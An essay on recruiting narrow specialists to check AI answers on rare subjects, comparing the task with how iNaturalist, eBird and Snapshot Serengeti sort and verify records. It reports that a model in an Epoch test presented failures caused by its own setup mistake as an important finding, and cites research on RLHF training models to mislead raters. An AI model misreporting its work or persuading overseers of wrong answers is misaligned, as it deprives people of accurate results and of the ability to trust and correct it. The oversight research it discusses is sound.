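# Recruiting Narrow Domain Experts to Check AI Outputs on Rare and Specialised Subjects

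## What specialists are asked to check, and how citizen science does it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject, and the companies that build them depend on people to judge whether the answers are good. Most of these people are general raters, who are paid to judge outputs on any subject without special knowledge of it. A general rater can see that a recipe leaves out the oven temperature, but will usually miss that a paragraph on a family of flies has swapped two wing veins. Catching that error takes a specialist, a person with deep knowledge of one narrow field, such as one family of beetles or one branch of virology.

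Narrow fields make up the long tail, the many subjects that each come up rarely. Citizen-science projects, in which volunteers collect and process scientific data, have worked on a similar problem for years. On iNaturalist, which began in 2008, people upload photographs of wild organisms and other people name the species. On eBird, birdwatchers submit lists of sightings, and automatic filters flag the unlikely ones for volunteer reviewers. Both projects settle easy cases with little effort and save their specialists for the hard ones.

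Citizen science and the checking of AI outputs already overlap. *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026) describes a small marsupial that a camera trap photographed in Colombia. Given the location and a description of the animal, a general-purpose AI model identified it as *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a real mammal not known to live in Colombia. Few people would have had reason to doubt the name. Juan Fernando Díaz Nieto, an expert at EAFIT University, confirmed that the animal was *Metachirus myosuros*.

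The study behind that report, by Gustavo Nicolas Paez Salamanca, also tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, on 10,000 photographs of Colombian vertebrates. It named the right species for 9.5% of them. The test was harsh because the model had to name a species for every photograph. It generally did better on species with many public photographs and worse on recently described ones. iNaturalist's volunteers supplied the identifications used as the answer key. Paez Salamanca advises using AI as a first step and sending uncertain or high-stakes records to specialists.

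### Three jobs for an overseer

Developers use people's judgments during a model's training, before its release and once it is in use. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) lists labels, reward signals and critiques as forms these judgments take in training. A label gives the right answer to a question, a reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to raise, and a critique describes in words what is wrong. Before release, people write test questions and grade the model's answers. Once the model is in use, reviewers check real outputs, perhaps because a user complained or an automatic check flagged the case for closer review.

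At each of these points, an overseer may measure an error rate, catch individual errors or supply training signal. The distinction matters because the amount of work grows at a very different rate for each task.

Measuring how often a model is wrong takes the least expert work. To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $e$ at the usual 95% confidence, a developer needs verdicts on about $p(1-p)(1.96/e)^2$ randomly drawn outputs. If about 5% of answers are wrong and the developer wants to estimate that rate to within one percentage point, this comes to roughly 1,800 verdicts, whether the model produced a million answers or a billion. But this gives only one rate for the whole pool. Estimating a separate rate for each of 10,000 narrow subjects with the same precision would take about 18 million verdicts, each from someone who knows the subject.

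The work of intercepting errors grows with the volume of output. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day, automatic checks flag 1% of them, and a specialist needs ten minutes to review each flagged answer. The reviews would take about 1,700 hours a day, or more than 200 specialists working full time, and would still miss the errors that the automatic checks didn't flag.

The cost of expert corrections used for training is harder to estimate. One correction can improve many later answers if the model generalises from it, so the cost depends more on how many separate things the model has to learn than on how many people use it. Corrections probably generalise least on rare subjects, where a correction about one genus of beetles may teach a model very little about another.

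Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for unaided people to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2016 definition about using limited human oversight well, while Bowman and colleagues focus on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

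To study this difficulty, Bowman and colleagues built on a proposal called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people work with the model but without expert help, and the specialists mark the result only at the end. In a small first trial, which used existing answer keys in place of specialists, people who could question a chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. This research aims to make the specialists unnecessary, whereas citizen-science projects keep them but try to use less of their time.

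Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it exceeds what experts can understand. They found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output. Their subject is code and experiments inside AI labs, where the reviewers at least share a field. Each rare or specialised subject has little output to check, but few people can understand it.

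### The life of one iNaturalist record

Suppose someone photographs a lady beetle, *Hippodamia sinuata*, with two pale lines converging on the pronotum, the plate behind its head. A related species, *Hippodamia convergens*, can have the same lines and appears on iNaturalist more than a hundred times as often. This record is invented, but the lookalikes and the rules are real.

The photographer uploads the picture to iNaturalist. According to the site's *What is the Data Quality Assessment and how do observations qualify*, a record is verifiable if it has a date, a location, and a photograph or sound, and the organism is wild. iNaturalist labels verifiable records "Needs ID". It labels a record of a potted plant, or one with an undated picture, "Casual", and that record goes no further.

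The site's computer-vision model suggests names. By default, the list contains only similar-looking species that a second model predicts for that location, according to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* If no lookalike occurs nearby, the site shows lookalikes from anywhere. Here *H. convergens* is listed first, and the photographer clicks it. A small icon marks the choice as a machine suggestion, although iNaturalist notes that nobody can tell whether a user followed the suggestion or just clicked it to save typing.

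A volunteer agrees, and the record becomes Research Grade. *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, by Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, states that a record needs at least two identifications, of which more than two thirds agree on the species. (A record can also earn the grade at a coarser level, below family, if the community votes that the identification can't be improved.) Anyone may identify, and experts get no extra weight. So two people have given a misidentified beetle Research Grade, and one of them may simply have accepted the machine's guess.

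Then a specialist in lady beetles comes across it. iNaturalist's *What if I disagree with someone's identification?* recommends adding an identification of one's own and giving the reason in a comment, and the specialist does so: *H. sinuata*. The site recalculates. iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* gives the score of any candidate name as

$$\text{score} = \frac{C}{C + D + A}$$

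where $C$ counts the identifications of that species or group and of anything inside it, $D$ counts identifications that contradict it, and $A$ counts people who accept the larger group but explicitly reject this member of it ("a *Hippodamia*, but not that one"). A name needs a score above two thirds and at least two identifications, and where several names qualify the site takes the most precise.

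*H. convergens* now has two votes for and one against. That is exactly two thirds, which is not enough, so the record falls back to the genus *Hippodamia*, which all three votes support, and returns to "Needs ID". The photographer reads the comment and switches to *H. sinuata*, which then has two of the three votes, still not enough. A second specialist agrees, bringing the count to three out of four, and the record becomes Research Grade again, this time under the correct name. The site labels the remaining vote for *H. convergens* a "maverick".

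The algorithm slightly favours dissent because, according to iNaturalist, dissenters are often correct. Dissent has the most effect early on. One specialist can overturn two casual votes, but if ten people had already agreed on *H. convergens*, it would have taken five dissenters to bring the score down to two thirds. With fewer dissenters, users can still reopen the record by voting that it needs more identifications.

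Every week iNaturalist exports its openly licensed Research Grade records to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a database used by researchers worldwide. The wrong name for the beetle may well have gone out in one of these exports. Records can be corrected indefinitely, and later exports include the corrections, but a scientist who downloaded the wrong name before it was corrected still has it. Such errors seem to be uncommon. In its own recent check, iNaturalist found that about 1% of Research Grade records were wrong.

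*The benefits of contributing to the citizen science platform iNaturalist* (Callaghan, Mesaglio and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph of a chewed elm leaf that a user uploaded on 31 July 2020. Within eight hours Charley Eiseman, an expert in the marks that insects leave on plants, suggested that it might be the first North American record of the elm zigzag sawfly, an invasive pest. Canadian agencies visited the site and collected specimens, and a search of existing elm photographs turned up more records. Callaghan, Mesaglio and colleagues suspect that thousands of comparable finds sit unnoticed on the platform because nobody has recognised them. As of January 2022, 92% of its 2.5 million users had uploaded observations but never identified anyone else's.

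### From a photograph to a model's answer

This identification pipeline sorts hard cases from easy ones, matches the hard ones to qualified people, combines their verdicts and reuses the results. All of these steps depend on finding and keeping the specialists. Each part has a plausible counterpart in checking the output of an AI model.

| Stage | An iNaturalist record | A model output |
|---|---|---|
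| Submission | A user uploads a photograph with a date and place | A user asks a question and the model answers |
| Sorting | Computer vision and the first volunteers deal with common species | Automatic checks and general raters pass routine answers and flag doubtful ones |
| Matching | Specialists browse their own group, or other users tag them | Routing: someone, or some program, chooses which specialist sees a flagged answer |
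| Combining verdicts | More than two thirds of identifiers, and at least two, agree | Several specialists judge, under a rule for settling disagreement |
| Reuse | Research databases take the record, and it can help train computer vision | Verdicts become training data, or criteria for a model that grades other models |
| Finding people | Volunteers turn up and choose what to identify | A developer recruits specialists and usually pays them |

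The parallel is limited in two ways. First, the beetle in a photograph belongs to one species however people vote, while many of the questions people ask a model have no single right answer. Taxonomists do sometimes redraw species boundaries (a porcupine in the Colombian study became a distinct species only in 2025, and the AI gave it the older name). Second, an identification is one short claim, and people who disagree about the species can fall back on a genus such as *Hippodamia*. A model's answer may run to two thousand words and contain forty claims, thirty-eight of them true, with no obvious equivalent of a genus for reviewers to agree on.

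The other difference between identifying a beetle and checking an AI output is that developers train models partly on human approval. Where raters cannot tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, that training rewards both equally, so the errors that survive will tend to be the ones raters miss. Some insects mimic others, but that resemblance evolved to fool predators and does not improve when it fools an identifier. iNaturalist also keeps out machine-made evidence by downgrading any record with an AI-altered image to "Casual", whereas people checking model outputs have only machine-made material to check. Agreement between two non-specialists is weak evidence that a photograph has been identified correctly, and it is probably weaker evidence that a chatbot's fluent answer is right.

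### Attempts so far

Nobody appears to have run a frontier model's outputs through a full pipeline of this kind, so the parallel is an inference from one field to another. Some projects come close. In astronomy, *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (2025) describes more than 2,500 volunteers working alongside AI to classify radio sources in telescope images. In early results from 97,000 classifications, volunteers and AI together identified complex shapes better than automated pipelines alone, and the volunteers were especially good at rare or ambiguous sources. But these volunteers look at images of the sky, where the right answer is again a fact about nature.

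The closest attempt comes from iNaturalist. When it announced the grant that funded the work, the organisation said it hoped to give users the reasons for a suggested species as well as the name, Scientific American reported. The resulting demo, which iNaturalist (2025) released that December, contains identification tips for about 150 species, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tips are based on some 1.27 million comments by 28 prolific identifiers and four staff members. iNaturalist filtered out short and unsuitable comments, then dropped every species with fewer than 50 remaining comments or fewer than three commenters. Users can vote on each tip and on the comments behind it, and iNaturalist saves the votes for the next version. Knowledgeable people can therefore judge the model's text, but the 50-comment threshold excludes most of the long tail of species.

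Users disagreed about the tips on the forum thread *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise*. The site's top identifier of *Lucilia*, a genus of flies, in the Americas found them more coherent and helpful than the comments they came from. Another user objected that some were subtly misleading in ways that only someone who already knew the subject could spot, and asked why the site did not simply quote the experts.

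An amateur in the same forum thread, for example, had read a tip for identifying *H. convergens* by the converging lines on its pronotum. The user began confirming records this way, then came to one where people were discussing *H. sinuata*. The comments that gave the tip had compared *H. convergens* with beetles of another genus, *Coccinella*. The tip worked for that comparison, but it did not separate *H. convergens* from its closest relatives. The user thought few if any of the evening's identifications were wrong, because *H. convergens* is much more common. A reader who applied the tip to a record of one of the rarer relatives would have misidentified it.

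The voting seems to have drawn little interest. One participant noticed that very few people were using the feedback tool, and another, who had watched iNaturalist present the project, guessed that the demo would not reach production.

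## Why models fail on rare subjects and general raters do not notice

Language models learn most of their facts from text, and there is little text about rare subjects. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by counting how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

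The models probably did worse on rare questions because their training data contained less relevant text, not because the questions were harder. People who could read the relevant background text showed the opposite pattern, scoring highest on the questions with the fewest documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting the documents they had matched to a sample of the questions, about 30% of the training text. The second version did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many documents, and both versions did badly on questions that had never had many.

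Larger models did better on questions about rare subjects, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM, to match people on these questions.

### How far the gap has narrowed

That estimate now looks far too pessimistic. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, they cut a passage off just before the answer and had the model either continue the passage or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model got either task right more than half the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts.

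The models recalled facts less reliably than they stored them. The researchers asked four questions about each fact, in different wordings and in both directions (for example, where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig there). When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. In the strongest models, the gap between popular and rare facts was only a few percentage points for storage but often more than 25 points for recall. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and reversed questions.

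So a current model has often stored a rare fact but may fail to produce it when the question doesn't resemble the text it learned from. Every fact in this test came from a Wikipedia article, though, so a specialist in one family of beetles would consider it well documented.

Longer answers leave more room for error. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had three language models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. Software split each response into 25 to 30 claims and looked for support for them in Wikipedia. Even frontier models made up some of what they wrote.

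The software may also have rejected some true claims, because Wikipedia has less information about obscure rivers. The researchers tried to correct for this by adding pages that link to the rare subjects. But they had to leave out the rarest subjects. Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, lists more than 426,000 rivers. Only about 4% of them have an English article that editors consider more than a stub, and the 81 most popular rivers attract a third of the page views. A "rare" river in this test is therefore better known than the great majority of rivers.

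A model can leave out more facts about rare subjects without making a larger share of false statements. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured the share of known facts that a model stated and the share of its statements that were true. GPT-5.4 stated 47% of the known facts about the most popular group of subjects and 34% about the least popular. But 69% of its statements about the least popular group were true, compared with 62% for the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 got worse on both measures as subjects became rarer.

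*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found a similar pattern in rare facts with several verified answers. Kimi-K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each missed every verified answer in just 2–3% of cases, but gave a complete answer only about half the time. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, missed every verified answer in 42% of cases. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points.

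These results suggest that the strongest models can now provide some accurate information about most rare subjects with a decent written record, but that their answers are often incomplete. Readers who don't know the subject will find omissions harder to notice than false statements, because an omission gives them nothing to look up.

### Why the answer stays fluent

A model's training data may contain only two documents about a particular fly but thousands of descriptions of other flies. From those, the model has learned that a description gives the body length, then the wing veins, then the months when adults are active. It can therefore write a convincing description of the fly even if it has to guess details such as the number of bristles and gets them wrong.

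Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this argument mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could use to infer them. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model will get at least about 20% of them wrong after its first stage of training.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore expects $p$ points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer cost $k$ points, the expected score from guessing would be

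$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is positive only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of three points, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

A penalty like this requires someone to recognise the wrong answer, which is easy on a test with an answer key but takes a specialist for an ordinary question about a rare fly.

### What people miss outside their own field

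Even highly educated people do badly on specialised questions outside their own field. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate wrote the questions, and others in the same field tried to answer them. People with similar training in a different field also tried, with free use of the web, and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

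On GPQA, the experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The outsiders got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The project paid writers more for questions that experts could answer and outsiders could not, so the gap is larger than it would be on ordinary specialised questions. Current models outscore both groups, so GPQA is of little use for ranking them, but it still shows how hard specialised questions can be for outsiders. Those who couldn't find the right answer in half an hour of searching probably couldn't have checked somebody else's.

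General raters can also miss errors in work that they feel able to judge. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark the type and severity of each error in human and machine translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. The translators could see the whole document. They ranked the systems very differently from the crowd workers who had scored the same competition, and they clearly preferred the human translations. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. A developer who relied on the crowd's scores could have concluded that machines already translated as well as people.

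Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over-trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers on a health website, and a language model had written the rest, which physicians had already sorted by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from a doctor. On average they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. The model was much weaker than today's, so its error rate is not evidence about current systems. The finding about readers probably still applies, because readers have changed far less than the models.

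A confident tone seems to influence people who can't check the facts in an answer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by varying how assertive a model's answers sounded. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in hesitant ones, even after accounting for the errors actually present.

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, which is cheaper than hiring specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, Szymanski and colleagues (2024) asked registered dietitians and clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers in their own fields, then gave language models the same task. The models' choices matched the dietitians' 68% of the time and the psychologists' 64%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Specialists also disagree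 with each other, so not every mismatch was a model error. Newer grading models are stronger and often use criteria written by specialists, which may help a good deal.

### What training on approval rewards

Developers use ratings like these to train models as well as to test them. If raters approve a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, a model that learns a fact and replaces a wrong answer with a right one raises its expected approval on that question by $a-b$. This difference may be large on a familiar subject, but it may be close to zero on one the raters don't understand, in which case training barely rewards the model for learning the fact.

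The model can also raise its approval by making its wrong answers more convincing, which increases $b$. A confident tone makes answers about flies, case law and kidney disease more persuasive, while a fact about one genus of flies improves very few answers. Training will therefore tend to favour persuasion over accuracy when raters can't spot the errors.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about long texts, or the computer programs it wrote, were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a model on people's approval, the models convinced more people but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the texts and 18% on the programs.

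These people lacked time rather than specialist knowledge, and the models were small by current standards. But a rater who can't understand a text has to judge the answer by how it looks, much as a rater with no time to read it does. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

### Identification tips that hold in only one place

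iNaturalist's demo of late 2025, in which Gemini summarised experts' comments, is useful for seeing what such errors look like. The model did not have to remember anything about the species, because the experts' own words were in front of it.

Filtering left iNaturalist with about 44,000 comments on 173 species. The model received only comments on records at species or subspecies level, and iNaturalist said it wanted to improve how it handled features of a whole genus and tips that apply only in some regions.

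The regional problem had already come up in an early trial. One person who contributed comments mostly identifies the common garter snake, *Thamnophis sirtalis*, along the Californian coast, where it nearly always has a red head. The species lives across much of North America, and snakes on the east coast have quite different colours, so the comments about colour didn't help there, although those about scales did. The same person thought the model had done well at separating two Californian newts, *Taricha torosa* and *Taricha granulosa*, which people often confuse.

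Another user gave the example of a caddisfly, *Nerophilus californicus*. Its colour is enough to identify it in Sonoma County, California, but in other parts of its range an identifier has to check finer anatomical details. An expert commenting on a photograph from Sonoma County has no reason to mention this, since both the expert and the person reading the comment can see where the photograph came from. When a model turns the comment into a general tip, it leaves out the location. The tip for *Hippodamia convergens* was misleading for a similar reason, because it left out that the comments behind it had compared the beetle only with a different genus.

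One user said the summary in the monarch butterfly example hadn't distorted the original comments much but was still a poor guide, because it made the same point twice, used terms that beginners wouldn't know and didn't say where the monarch's lookalikes live. A general rater could check a summary like this against the comments and find nothing wrong. To notice that the lookalikes' locations are missing, a rater has to know which other species a reader might confuse with the monarch.

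Most of these comments date from October 2025, before users could try the demo, so they describe an early trial, a single published example and problems people expected. Nobody has counted how many of the 150 summaries contain errors, and most may be fine. The summaries link to the original comments, and from there a careful reader can find the location. Showing the best comments unchanged, as several users wanted, would keep the expert's wording next to the photograph that explains it.

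### An oriole with a blackbird's markings

Another error on iNaturalist came from a photograph edited with AI. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*, a photographer in central Brazil took a picture of an epaulet oriole and asked an AI tool to make it "look better". The tool added parts of a red-winged blackbird, a mainly North American species that nobody had seen in that part of Brazil, and the altered picture was then recorded as a sighting of that species.

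Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code* describes how the ecologist Alexander Lees and colleagues, including iNaturalist staff, reproduced the problem for a commentary published in 2026. They gave Google's Gemini a photograph of a South American oriole, with the same request to make it look better. The new image showed a flash of red on the bird's wing. They thought it might fool an expert ornithologist or a computer-vision system into identifying the bird as a red-winged blackbird.

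The tool may have filled in unclear parts of the photograph with the features most common in its training images of similar black birds. If so, a rare subject is especially at risk, because every edit could make it look more like a common relative. Similarly, a chatbot asked to tidy up a specialist's paragraph could replace an unusual technical term with a familiar one that means something else. The specialist would probably notice, but a later reader would have no reason to suspect the change.

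Specialist knowledge cannot always catch this kind of error. An expert who looks at the altered photograph sees a red-winged blackbird's markings, and the original evidence is gone. The Brazilian record may have stood out because of its location. If the tool had turned one common local bird into another, the record would have looked ordinary. Lees recommends that platforms authenticate images and check the data stored with each file.

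Experts do better when the whole image is invented. Kris Anderson, who has made more than 26,000 identifications on iNaturalist, came across a picture of a supposed dead leaf mantis from Malaysia. To most people it would have looked like any other mantis with a leaf-shaped shield. Anderson noticed that the head, antennae and body patterns didn't match anything known in the genus, and concluded that the picture was AI-generated.

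Users have flagged about 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images for AI use, the Irish Examiner reported. That is about two in a million, but it leaves out any AI use that nobody noticed. Lees thinks small edits are probably much more common than complete fakes, and they are also harder to see.

### When the graders know the job

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. The staff know this work better than any general rater and know what they would accept from a colleague, though they are not specialists in a rare subject, as Anderson is.

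*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in the October round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The staff would have rejected or sent back every task.

GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. An outsider reading only the write-up would easily have missed the mistake, because the result looked clear and included a percentage. To catch it, a reviewer had to know that a low limit can produce this pattern and then check how GPT-6 Astra had set up the experiment.

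Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. The tasks reflect one organisation's needs and tastes, so another employer might have judged the work differently.

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports similar results from a separate test of office work. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, which anybody could see. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would find only by combining several sources.

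### Whether better models and web search will solve it

These problems may be temporary. Models are improving quickly and can now look up facts they haven't stored. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. The gap in stored facts has almost closed for subjects with a Wikipedia page, and models already outscore specialists on many questions.

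Search also helps models with rare subjects. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the right Wikipedia paragraph along with each question, the models did better on rare subjects than on common ones. Using an ordinary search program to find the paragraphs also improved accuracy, especially on rare subjects. Today's models search far more skilfully than that program did.

A model's reply is probably right about facts that someone has written down clearly under a name that belongs to only one thing. Facts about rare subjects often fail one of these conditions. English Wikipedia has articles on eight different Colorado Rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues found that more than 3,000 river names in their data were shared or ambiguous. The search program that Kandpal and colleagues used was also somewhat worse at finding the right text for rare subjects.

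The text a model would need on a rare subject often doesn't exist. Thirty-two of iNaturalist's most experienced people had written well over a million comments between them, yet only 173 species had enough useful comments to summarise. For many other species, only a few specialists know how to tell them apart, or the explanation is in a comment that makes sense only beside its photograph.

Better models will make fewer errors, and that matters more to most users than whether a rater can spot the ones that remain. But the remaining errors will take more work to find. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and a general rater notices half of its errors. The rater finds one error in every ten answers. If the error rate falls to 2% and the errors become so subtle that the rater notices only one in ten, the rater has to read 500 answers to find one error. A specialist who noticed every error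 would still have to read 50.

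## Sorting hard cases from easy ones

Sorting is meant to give specialists a smaller pile of answers in which errors are more common, so that they don't have to read 50 answers to find one error. How well it works depends on what share of the wrong answers reaches the pile and how many right answers end up there too. Specialists can count the right answers as they read the pile. The share of wrong answers that reaches the pile is much harder to measure, because it also depends on errors in the answers nobody has checked.

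### Flagging unlikely records

Most eBird records have no photograph to check, so the project checks whether each report is likely. Volunteers who know a region write a filter for it, which lists the largest number of each species they would expect at each time of year. In eBird's example, the filter for Lubbock County, Texas, accepts a report of ten Chihuahuan Ravens but flags a report of eleven. It also flags a single Barn Swallow in January and every report of a Common Raven, because the limit for that species is zero all year.

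A flagged record stays hidden from the public until a volunteer reviewer judges it. The site immediately asks the observer for details, and the reviewer weighs the notes, photographs or recordings against how unusual the report is. The review can take a few seconds if the evidence is good. A poorly documented record may wait a long time, because the reviewer has to write to the observer and some regions have only one or two reviewers.

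*Emergent Filters* (Kelling, Yu and colleagues, 2011) reports that birdwatchers submitted almost 18 million observations in 2010. Filters flagged 4% of them, or about 720,000, and reviewers rejected 1.5% of those, or one in 67. There were a little over 450 reviewers, so each had about 1,600 flagged records to check on average. The effort may still have been worthwhile if the flagged records included most of the errors. We can't tell from these figures whether they did, because reviewers rarely look at the other 96%.

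Some of the unnecessary flags come from filters that cover too large an area. According to Virginia DWR, the state's wildlife agency, Dark-eyed Juncos breed along Skyline Drive, high in the Blue Ridge Mountains, but are rare in about 99% of the area the filter covers. A birdwatcher there can therefore get a flag for reporting an ordinary bird. A filter for model outputs that treated all insects as one subject would have the same problem.

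Kelling and colleagues built a filter from past records instead. For Jefferson County, New York, they calculated how often each species appeared on checklists around each day of the year, and flagged reports from times when that frequency was below 5%. This filter produced more than 3,000 flags, compared with 750 from the local expert's filter. They then used a statistical model to class observers as high or low in expertise, and automatically accepted unusual records from the high-expertise group.

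That brought the number of flags back to about where it had been, but the new filter caught subtler mistakes. For example, less experienced observers were reporting American Tree Sparrows too early in autumn, and many beginners confuse this species with Chipping Sparrows. The expert's filter would normally have let such records through.

In *eBird* (2013), Kelling, Lagoze and colleagues tested a similar filter in two counties, where it flagged 7–8% of records. Observers the model classed as experts had submitted 76% of the flagged records in one county and 62% in the other. Reviewers confirmed more than 95% of the experts' flagged records for a group of easily confused species. Automatically accepting experts' flagged records would therefore save most of the review work but let in a few errors.

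This shortcut assumes that expertise carries over from one case to the next. Kelling and colleagues warned in 2011 that an expert birder at home may be less expert elsewhere. Similarly, a model that is nearly always right about birds may be less reliable on flies.

### Errors that look ordinary

Filters like eBird's are good at catching surprising errors. But they leave "no way to verify plausible but erroneous entries", as Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016) put it in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*.

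Streby, Anonymous and colleagues tested this in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects* by submitting invented sightings to eBird from 196 made-up accounts. All 19,295 sightings that fitted the filters entered the database. Of 93 that fell just outside them, 27 got in, and the other 66 were either rejected or still waiting more than two years later.

The paper is a fierce attack on eBird, and three of its four authors are anonymous. It concludes that eBird rejects at least 71% of true but unexpected sightings. The experiment can't show this, because the sightings it submitted were false and came with stock descriptions, so reviewers were right to reject them. But it does show that a false report passes if it is ordinary enough. eBird has some protection against this, since experienced users can report a misidentified photograph, and the site rechecks all of a region's old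 records whenever its filter changes.

Filters that flag rare species are also better at catching common species mistaken for rare ones than rare species mistaken for common ones. Suppose people photograph 10,000 *Hippodamia convergens*, a common lady beetle, and 100 of its rare relative *H. sinuata*. They mistake 1% of the common beetles for the rare species and half of the rare beetles for the common one. Of the 150 records labelled *H. sinuata*, 100 are wrong, so these records are well worth flagging. Of the 9,950 records labelled *H. convergens*, only 50 are wrong. The filter would miss those 50, which are half of all the *H. sinuata* photographed.

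Language models probably make the second kind of error more often, since they tend to fill gaps with what is usual for similar subjects. A filter could catch a drug dose above the normal maximum or an impossibly large measurement for a fly. But if a model gives a rare fly the wing veins of a common one, every detail is within the normal range. To catch that error, a filter would have to flag the question because it is about a rare fly, even if the answer looks ordinary.

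### Flagging disagreement

Snapshot Serengeti finds hard cases by asking many people to identify the animals in the same set of pictures. It runs on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help researchers process data. By 2013, the project's 225 automatic cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park had taken 1.2 million sets of pictures. The volunteers are untrained and choose from a list of 48 species and groups.

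Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2015) report in *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* that the site stops showing a picture if the first five volunteers see no animal, if ten in total see none, if ten give the same answer, or if 25 name an animal without ten of them agreeing. The species with the most votes becomes the final answer.

There is no "I don't know" button, because volunteers overused one in an early trial. The project measures doubt from the spread of their answers instead, using an index called evenness:

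$$J = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln S}$$

Here $S$ is the number of species that volunteers named and $p_i$ is the share of votes for species $i$. The project sets $J$ to 0 if everyone agrees, and $J$ is 1 if the votes are equally divided. Suppose seven people say wildebeest, five say buffalo and three say topi, a kind of antelope. Wildebeest wins, but $J$ is 0.95, so an expert should probably look at the picture. With fourteen votes for wildebeest and one for topi, $J$ would be 0.35.

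Swanson and colleagues (2016) compared the winning answers with experts' answers for 3,829 randomly chosen pictures. The two sets of answers matched on 97.9% of the pictures, or 98.6% after leaving out 29 that the experts couldn't identify either. Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues report in *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (2016) that single volunteers were right 88.6% of the time. Five volunteers were enough to get 90% of the pictures right, so most needed far fewer than 25 opinions.

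Volunteers did worse on rare animals. Their combined answers were right every time for giraffes, but only 70% of the time for jackals and 50% for aardwolves, which are small insect-eating relatives of hyenas. Volunteers both missed rare species and reported them when they were absent.

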